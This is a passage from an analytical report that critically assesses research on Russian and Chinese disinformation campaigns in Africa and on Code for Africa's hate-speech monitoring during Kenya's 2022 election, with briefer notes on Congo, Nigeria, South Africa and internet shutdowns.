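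Russia certainly encouraged such activists. Its ambassador attended meetings of the Groupe des Patriotes du Mali, which had campaigned for military cooperation since 2017. In 2019 the ambassador accepted the group's petition, which supposedly had 8 million signatures. That would be more than a third of Mali's population, children included, so the number is hard to believe even if some signatories lived abroad.

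DFRLab carried out the second study with CfA, and Cheboi co-wrote it. *Local support for Russia increased on Facebook before Burkina Faso military coup* counted references to Wagner on pages with administrators in Burkina Faso. There were 66 in the two years to 12 September 2021, and 1,240 from then until 26 January 2022, two days after the coup. The increase followed a Reuters report that Mali was negotiating with Wagner.

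The researchers called this a 19-fold increase, but the second period was much shorter. Their figures for local news outlets also cover periods of different lengths, so it is better to compare daily rates:

| Mentions of Wagner | Before the Reuters report | Afterwards | Increase in daily rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook pages run from Burkina Faso | 66 in two years | 1,240 in 136 days | about 100-fold |
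| Articles in local news outlets | 4 in 254 days | 93 in 144 days | about 40-fold |

The news outlets' sudden interest came from covering a big story in a neighbouring country. Russian propaganda is a poor explanation, since the outlets were more sceptical of Wagner than the Facebook pages were. Much of the increase on Facebook probably has the same cause, though the pages were more enthusiastic. Their readers were too, with engagements per post rising from about 83 to 282.

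The study found no significant coordination among the Burkinabe pages. At least 42 other pages copied a Radio Omega post about an offer of Russian instructors, some within minutes, but a few credited the station and the researchers found no sign that the copying was planned. One page, "Wagner Burkina Faso", appeared three days after the Reuters report and soon claimed that Wagner had arrived in Mali, using an old photograph from Syria. It had one administrator, in Burkina Faso, and eventually more than 26,000 followers. The study does not show whether the administrator acted from conviction or for money.

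People also had reasons to be angry. French troops had fought in the region for years while jihadist attacks in Burkina Faso got worse. In November 2021, residents blocked a French convoy because they suspected it of carrying weapons to terrorists. That suspicion was part of a false story about France, which people were readier to believe because France had failed to protect them.

In *Russia's African Toolkit* (2021), Limonier and Laruelle argued that Russian media succeeded mainly because African actors used their content for their own political purposes. The Burkinabe evidence fits that explanation better than a centrally directed campaign. Le Roux and Knight went further in 2023, writing that the "ripple effects" of Russian campaigns in Mali and the Central African Republic had increased calls for Russian help in Burkina Faso. The earlier study shows that support rose after the news from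 Mali, but it cannot separate the effect of propaganda from that of the news.

### The claim about 44 pro-Chinese writers

Cheboi also claimed that China had recruited 44 African academics, political activists and media pundits. He said they published pro-Chinese opinion articles in local media without disclosing their links to Chinese state-affiliated agencies. His evidence was that many of the articles seemed coordinated, with authors in different countries using identical phrases.

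The presentation does not name the writers or quote the articles, so readers cannot check the number from it. Identical wording suggests a common source, but writers could have copied the same embassy statement or Chinese news report without contact with an official. To establish recruitment, iLAB would have needed evidence such as payments, contracts or correspondence. It may have had such evidence, but Cheboi did not present any.

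China's better-documented methods are often public. Cheboi cited an announcement that China Media Group, a state broadcaster, had partnered with 36 African media organisations. Such agreements can put official Chinese views into African news, but an announced partnership is different from a writer hiding a sponsor.

### The Africa Center's count

*Mapping a Surge of Disinformation in Africa* (2024), published by the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, has the largest count of campaigns. It lists 189 documented campaigns and attributes 80 (42%) to Russia. Russia also sponsored the most Africa-wide campaigns, with 16, followed by China with five. These figures broadly match the emphasis of ADDO's work, but the centre is part of the US Defense Department, and the US government is a rival of both countries.

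It is also unclear how independent of ADDO the count is. The notes to a radio interview, *Disinformation Campaigns on the African Continent*, credit more than 30 African research, media and fact-checking organisations without naming them, and CfA may have been one. The centre knew CfA's work, because it hosts Cheboi's presentation on its website. Le Roux and Knight wrote that DFRLab had identified nine of the 23 campaigns in the centre's earlier report, from 2022.

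The centre's 2022 text gives a total of more than 50 campaigns, at least 16 of them Russian. Russia was responsible for 70% of the campaigns in Le Roux and Knight's total, but possibly less than a third of those in the centre's. A rising total may also mean that more people are looking for campaigns. The total is a poor measure of reach, because a campaign counts once whether it reaches a few hundred people or several million.

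The centre reports that content about Niger rose by 6,645% on 45 Telegram channels belonging to the Russian state or Wagner in the month after the July 2023 coup. It says Wagner-linked networks had twice tried to start coup rumours beforehand, but the surge came after soldiers had seized power.

### After Prigozhin

According to the Africa Center, Russia's new Africa Corps military force and African Initiative, a news service connected to Russian intelligence, were absorbing Wagner's disinformation work after Prigozhin died. ADDO found that African Initiative employed former Wagner associates, according to DFRLab. The service publishes in English, French, Russian and Arabic.

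Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, has since examined 76 internal documents from "The Company", an organisation that Russia's foreign intelligence service led. Former Prigozhin employees used them to report on smear campaigns and election interference in Africa and Latin America. The documents are much better evidence of who gave the orders than a map of Facebook administrators, though staff may exaggerate their success to their superiors.

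Some pro-Kremlin content still comes from local producers. DFRLab's *Fringe YouTube channels promote pro-Kremlin narratives in Africa* (2024) examined twenty channels and traced two to people and companies in South Africa and Cameroon, but could not attribute the other eighteen. Some of the twenty falsely claimed that Africans could travel to Russia without a visa.

Will Brown's *The bear and the bot farm* (2025), a paper for the European Council on Foreign Relations, also found that Russian propaganda drew on existing hostility to France. But that hostility may not be enough to keep Russia popular. *Back to the Shadows* (2026), a paper from the South African think tank SAIIA, argues that Russia's presence depends on how people judge the security it offers, and reports military setbacks in the Sahel. Such setbacks make films about heroic instructors less persuasive.

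CfA has begun to answer Russian narratives directly through TruthAfrica, a project with Polish partners. One TruthAfrica article, written for EUvsDisinfo, a website of the EU's diplomatic service, disputes Russia's image as a country without a colonial past, citing its failed attempt to gain a foothold in Madagascar in the 1700s and its expansion in Europe and Asia. The article also describes Soviet support for African liberation movements as interference, a description many veterans of those movements would reject. Because the article is a political argument, it should be judged differently from an investigation of online accounts.

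Russia's opponents use fake accounts too. The network that RFI and France 24 exposed in March 2026 attacked Russia's presence in the Sahel as well as the military governments there. According to allAfrica's *How a Disinformation Network Is Destabilising the Alliance of Sahel States*, two fake news outlets led about ten similar accounts. They helped spread an AI-generated broadcast in which Burkina Faso appeared to send two battalions to Iran. One post of the broadcast got more than 500,000 views on X.

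### French and other Western operations

Western operations in the region are well documented. In December 2020, Facebook took down a French network of 84 accounts, nine groups and six pages that had been attacking Russia in posts aimed at Malians. It also removed French and Russian networks that had been fighting each other in the Central African Republic. Graphika and Stanford's *More-troll Kombat* describes how the rival operators used basic open-source research to expose each other's fake accounts, and how they became Facebook friends.

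It is unclear whether ADDO has investigated a French or other Western operation in similar detail, so the objection about its funders remains unanswered. DFRLab mentioned the French network in its Mali study. But in the longer report, which CfA contributed to and the Danish embassy in Washington funded, Le Roux and Knight cited Facebook's announcement only in a passage about Russian campaigns.

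## How the work was used in elections, from Kenya in 2022 onwards

CfA's best-documented election project was in Kenya, which voted on 9 August 2022. *Digital Threats to Elections* (Watson and Habte, 2024) says that hate speech had helped to cause mass violence there after the December 2007 election, when more than 1,200 people died and close to 300,000 had to leave their homes. In 2022 CfA led a consortium called MAPEMA (Swahili for "early", according to UN News, 2023), which watched social media for hate speech and incitement and alerted people who could respond.

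The other members were Shujaaz, a youth media company known for its comics, and AIfluence, a Nairobi company that runs campaigns through people with small online followings. UNDP and OHCHR, the UN's development and human rights bodies, supported them as part of a wider project. *End Term Evaluation Report for the Project on Enhancing Early Warning* (Kabongah, 2023) puts the project's budget at $1 million from the UN Peacebuilding Fund and about $568,000 from Germany. The money also paid for local peace groups and other offline work.

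MAPEMA was separate from ADDO, and neither DFRLab nor the DT Institute belonged to it. However, CfA used ADDO's website to publish a report on the early detection of hate speech in the election.

### From a post to a response

If a candidate posted an ethnic insult on Facebook, CfA might notice it through its watchlist of candidates or its list of hateful terms, which also covered 15 local languages, according to Watson and Habte. Dashboards showed analysts when use of a listed term suddenly rose.

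The National Cohesion and Integration Commission (NCIC), the state body that monitors hate speech, then checked CfA's cases. CfA was also training NCIC's staff, through 11 sessions and 16 days of one-to-one help at their offices. NCIC needed the help because it had few people who could monitor social media. But the check was less independent because CfA had taught the commission how to investigate such cases.

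After NCIC confirmed a case, it could investigate the author with the public prosecutor, or the platform could remove the post. CfA and its partners gained priority access for reporting cases to Twitter by holding four round tables with technology companies and other groups. According to Kabongah, these meetings also led Twitter to delete inciting videos.

The consortium and its partners also tried to answer hateful posts with their own messages. More than 30 state and non-state bodies shared their findings in a "peace messaging hub", according to UNDP's *PBF Project Progress Report* (2023). Influencers and 14 local-language radio stations then spread the agreed messages. In the weeks just before and after the vote, hub members in 25 counties used a WhatsApp group to report 114 incidents and responded jointly to 77.

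Shujaaz changed its material as it found out what young people thought. It learned from surveys that many were confused about how to vote, so it invited an election official to explain the process. When its audience lost interest in posts about the main parties, Shujaaz switched to posts about governors and other local offices.

### What the 812 cases count

Cheboi reported 812 cases of hate speech and incitement, all of which NCIC had validated. Other documents from the project give different totals:

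| Source | Period | Cases | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheboi | "Monitoring period", no dates given | 812 | Hate speech and incitement validated by NCIC |
| Code for Africa | 31 May to 20 October 2022 | 893 | Hate speech and incitement identified by CfA |
| Kabongah | To September 2022 | Over 800 | Hate speech, incitement and false information |
| UNDP | To September 2022 | 947 | Hate speech, incitement and false information |

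If the first two totals cover the same months, NCIC confirmed 91% of CfA's cases. UNDP's total is higher than CfA's even though its count ends earlier, perhaps because it also counts cases of false information. But Kabongah and UNDP give the same breakdown for different totals: 240 cases of false information, 126 forwarded to other organisations and 60 under investigation. At least one of them probably combined figures from different dates.

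These totals cover only the hate speech that analysts found with a particular word list, on platforms they could search, in the time they had. The list would miss an insult in an unlisted language or an unusual spelling. Cheboi believed that the true amount of hate speech Kenyans posted was significantly higher.

Before the election, Facebook said it had acted on more than 37,000 pieces of content in the six months to 30 April, according to Nation's *How undercover probe caught Facebook napping on Kenya elections* (2022). The figure is not directly comparable with CfA's, because Facebook was applying its own rules and CfA's count began a month later, but it suggests that CfA saw only a small part of the problem.

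The number of cases was high just before and after the vote, but fell markedly once the electoral commission announced on 15 August that William Ruto had beaten Raila Odinga. Tensions may have eased as the dispute moved to the Supreme Court. But CfA produced daily reports only around the vote, so its analysts may also have searched less intensively afterwards. Some abuse continued in another form, as women who had lost their races received misogynistic insults. Cheboi had not yet seen coordinated attacks of this kind.

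### Hired accounts, closed groups and false results

A person can post hate speech alone and under their own name, so the 812 cases are not a count of coordinated campaigns or fake accounts. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour can also involve no hate speech, as when thirty fake accounts praise a candidate's road-building. Cheboi classed hate speech as disinformation only when people knowingly shared something misleading to cause harm, and did not say how many of the 812 cases met that test.

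Global Voices interviewed three influencers who had worked for Ruto's party and found independent evidence of paid influence. The influencers earned about 1,000 shillings ($7) a campaign and about 50,000 shillings a month before the vote, which implies some 50 campaigns a month. One said candidates had bought entire Facebook groups to control what appeared in them.

The Kenyan blogger Cyprian Nyakundi said that making a hashtag trend takes more than 30 accounts and over 1,600 posts in about two hours. One influencer typically runs at least ten accounts, so a small team could supply enough of them. This supports Cheboi's description of an industry, but three people from one side are too few to establish how large it was or how much Odinga's campaign used it.

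CfA also followed some closed messaging groups. The groups averaged about 1,000 messages a fortnight, but some reached about 15,000 during peak debates. Much of the discussion was about planning rallies and other local events, but supporters of both camps used banned hate words against each other, and organisers regularly posted inflammatory material to mobilise people.

Cheboi told Global Voices that people regard WhatsApp groups as safe spaces. The UN project gave the NCIC phones to monitor these groups. The phones may have helped prevent violence, but they also helped a state body read conversations that members thought were private, during an election in which the government had a stake.

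Before the official result was announced, many posts gave their own totals. CfA's fact-checkers could not debunk them, presumably because there was no final figure to compare them with. Some of the posts may have been honest, since the electoral commission transmitted results from polling stations in real time, as Agbele explains in *Disinformation in Kenya's 2022 election*, and people could add up those that had arrived. But even an accurate partial count can mislead if the missing stations favour the other candidate. Cheboi thought Twitter and TikTok had limited the spread of these posts by labelling them.

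Sock puppets also impersonated the commission's chair, Wafula Chebukati, one of its members, Juliana Cherera, and David Murathe, a senior politician in the Jubilee Party. According to iLAB's guide in Daily Maverick, the operators posted inflammatory claims to go viral and gain followers, so their motive may have been commercial. Cherera and three other commissioners publicly rejected the result, which would have made even a startling statement in her name believable. Doctored pictures and videos, some of them on TikTok, also presented Chebukati as an ally of Ruto's party.

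### Other studies of the same election

Independent research was much harsher about the platforms. Mozilla's *Facebook, TikTok, and Twitter fell short of their election integrity promises* (2022) presents Odanga Madung's finding that misinformation on them had deeply worsened the uncertainty after the vote. Cheboi and Madung could both be right, since a company can label some false tallies and miss many others. But CfA relied on the companies' cooperation to report cases, which gave it a reason to be diplomatic.

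The campaign group Global Witness had already tested Facebook with adverts containing hate speech in English and Swahili. Facebook's systems failed to detect it, according to ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation. An advert should be easier to catch than an ordinary post, because Facebook reviews adverts before they run.

Agbele argues that false information helped reduce voters' confidence in the electoral process. That is plausible, but voters also saw four of the seven commissioners reject the result, which would have shaken their confidence even without false information on social media.

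Other organisations besides CfA also looked for hate speech. Search for Common Ground's *Social Media Listening Analysis* (2022) covered Facebook and TikTok in six counties, mostly on the coast, from 15 July to 15 September. IFES, an international organisation that supports elections, agreed to help the electoral commission monitor hate speech with a purpose-built AI tool.

Overlapping projects like these could help estimate the total number of cases. Suppose one team found 800 cases, another found 200 in the same places and weeks, and 40 appeared on both lists. The first team would have caught 40 of the second team's 200, or a fifth. If it caught a fifth of all cases, the total would be about 4,000. The estimate would be too low if both teams used similar word lists, because they would tend to find the same posts and miss the same ones.

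### Congo, Nigeria and South Africa

In the Democratic Republic of Congo's 2023 election, CfA flagged campaigns to discredit the national electoral commission. It blamed false information for widespread scepticism online, including voters' concerns about irregularities in some regions. But some irregularities were real, so criticism of the commission was not in itself disinformation. Many polling stations opened late, and the commission itself later annulled the votes of 82 candidates over fraud and other offences.

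*Tackling Disinformation, Information Manipulation and Interference in Four African Elections* gives a clearer Congolese example, a rumour that biometric voter registration would expose people's HIV status. Such a rumour can keep people from voting without changing their minds about any candidate.

The false story about a Russian hacker and Nigeria's electoral commission appeared on 11 March 2023, two weeks after the presidential vote. The commission's online portal had failed to publish the presidential results on time, so people already had a reason to suspect tampering. The story is a good example of a false claim about an election, but CfA did not report how many people saw it, so it is poor evidence of a large campaign.

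False claims about the count also circulated in South Africa's 2024 election. *Tackling Disinformation, Information Manipulation and Interference in Four African Elections* describes networks that accused the electoral commission of manipulating results to favour the ruling party. That party lost its majority for the first time since 1994, which makes the accusation less plausible. The paper also describes paid "nano-influencers" who promoted misleading stories.

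Generative AI has made such campaigns easier to produce. The violent images that Cheboi described in Kenya in 2022 required fairly complex editing software and some design skill. Watson and Habte report that deepfakes were also circulating, but Cheboi's Kenyan examples were mostly doctored pictures, memes and animated images. People with no design training can now produce similar material with an image generator.

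AI-written text may be a bigger problem for investigators. Nyakundi said a hashtag campaign needed original posts so that Twitter would not flag the accounts as bots. In 2022 someone had to write those 1,600 posts, but a chatbot can now produce them in minutes. Copied text, one of the warning signs CfA gave voters in 2024, will therefore become less useful. Timing and account history should remain more reliable, because rewording a post changes neither.

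### Whether the monitoring changed anything

The clearest result in Kenya came from fact-checking. After CfA and its partners shared about 300 fact-checks with technology companies, Facebook labelled more than 550,000 posts, or about 1,800 per fact-check. Facebook can label this many because it can apply one verdict to many copies of a claim. The project did not measure whether people who saw the labels stopped believing the posts.

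The evidence on removals is weaker. Kabongah writes in his summary that all of the more than 800 cases eventually came down, but his table lists only 126 as forwarded to other organisations. NCIC's chief executive said only that "some" of the messages had come down. UNDP reports that the project addressed over 70% of the cases, but it counts both counter-messages and investigations as addressing a case, so an addressed post could still be online.

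The project used prosecutions as one of its measures of success. In 2017, the comparison year, there were 106 reported cases of hate speech and 12 prosecutions. For 2022, Kabongah and UNDP report 60 investigations under this measure but give no number of prosecutions. This leaves the project without evidence that people who incited violence faced any penalty, although it does not show that the investigations failed, since courts are slow.

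Kabongah also credits the project with helping to keep the election peaceful, relying heavily on the views of people involved in it. In his online survey of influencers and researchers who worked for the project, 90.9% said that coordination had improved. The published percentages imply only 66 respondents, and Kabongah acknowledges that they may not represent the wider public. Kenya's 2013 election, nine years before MAPEMA, was also largely peaceful, so a calm election is weak evidence that the monitoring worked.

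The influencers hired to promote peace were also less neutral than the project had hoped. When the commission announced the presidential result, some abandoned that role and started to "demand justice". Many had presumably supported the losing side.

Watson and Habte present MAPEMA as a good example because its members learned and adapted during the campaign. The changes at Shujaaz support that. But the consortium had no time for a baseline survey, so it could not compare people's attitudes before and after its work. Watson and Habte also selected cases that funders or the organisations themselves considered successful. Germany's foreign ministry paid for their review, and the German government had helped fund the Kenyan project.

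The project also started late. CfA's count began ten weeks before the vote, and the project manager arrived in April, about four months after the project began. According to Watson and Habte, contractors who spread disinformation for candidates often start soon after the previous election, while most funding to counter them covers only the six months before and after a vote.

Madrid-Morales, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *How civil society coalition-building affects information integrity during elections*, also call for work between elections. They interviewed 36 people from civil society, fact-checking, regulation and the media in Congo, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa. They found broad coalitions promising, such as those connecting fact-checkers with community media and grassroots groups. The interviews are good evidence of how organisations cooperate, but they cannot show whether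 voters believed fewer false stories. A better test of that would be to broadcast corrections in some randomly chosen areas before others and survey people in both.

The Kenyan project did impress other institutions. UN peacekeeping missions in Congo and Mali asked CfA for guidance on identifying incitement and coordinated disinformation.

### When a government cuts the connection

Tanzania's government cut internet access for several days from 29 October 2025, the day of the general election, as protests broke out. MAPEMA's method would fail at the first step in such conditions, because analysts need public posts to search. The posts that still get out come disproportionately from people who are abroad or can get around the block, so they give a distorted picture. Fact-checkers also lose their main way of reaching the public, while rumours can still spread by word of mouth.

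Election monitors in Uganda faced the same problem in 2021. According to Watson and Habte, when the government shut down the internet, the Women's Situation Room, a monitoring project that included the women's network WOUGNET, set up a toll-free number for reporting incidents. The Kenyan project likewise used radio and a text-message service that it had revived.

Monitors can learn about a fight at a polling station by phone, but phone calls are little help in finding out whether thirty accounts have the same operator. MAPEMA also relied on a state commission to confirm its cases and act on them, and a government that has just shut down the internet is unlikely to give monitors that kind of help.
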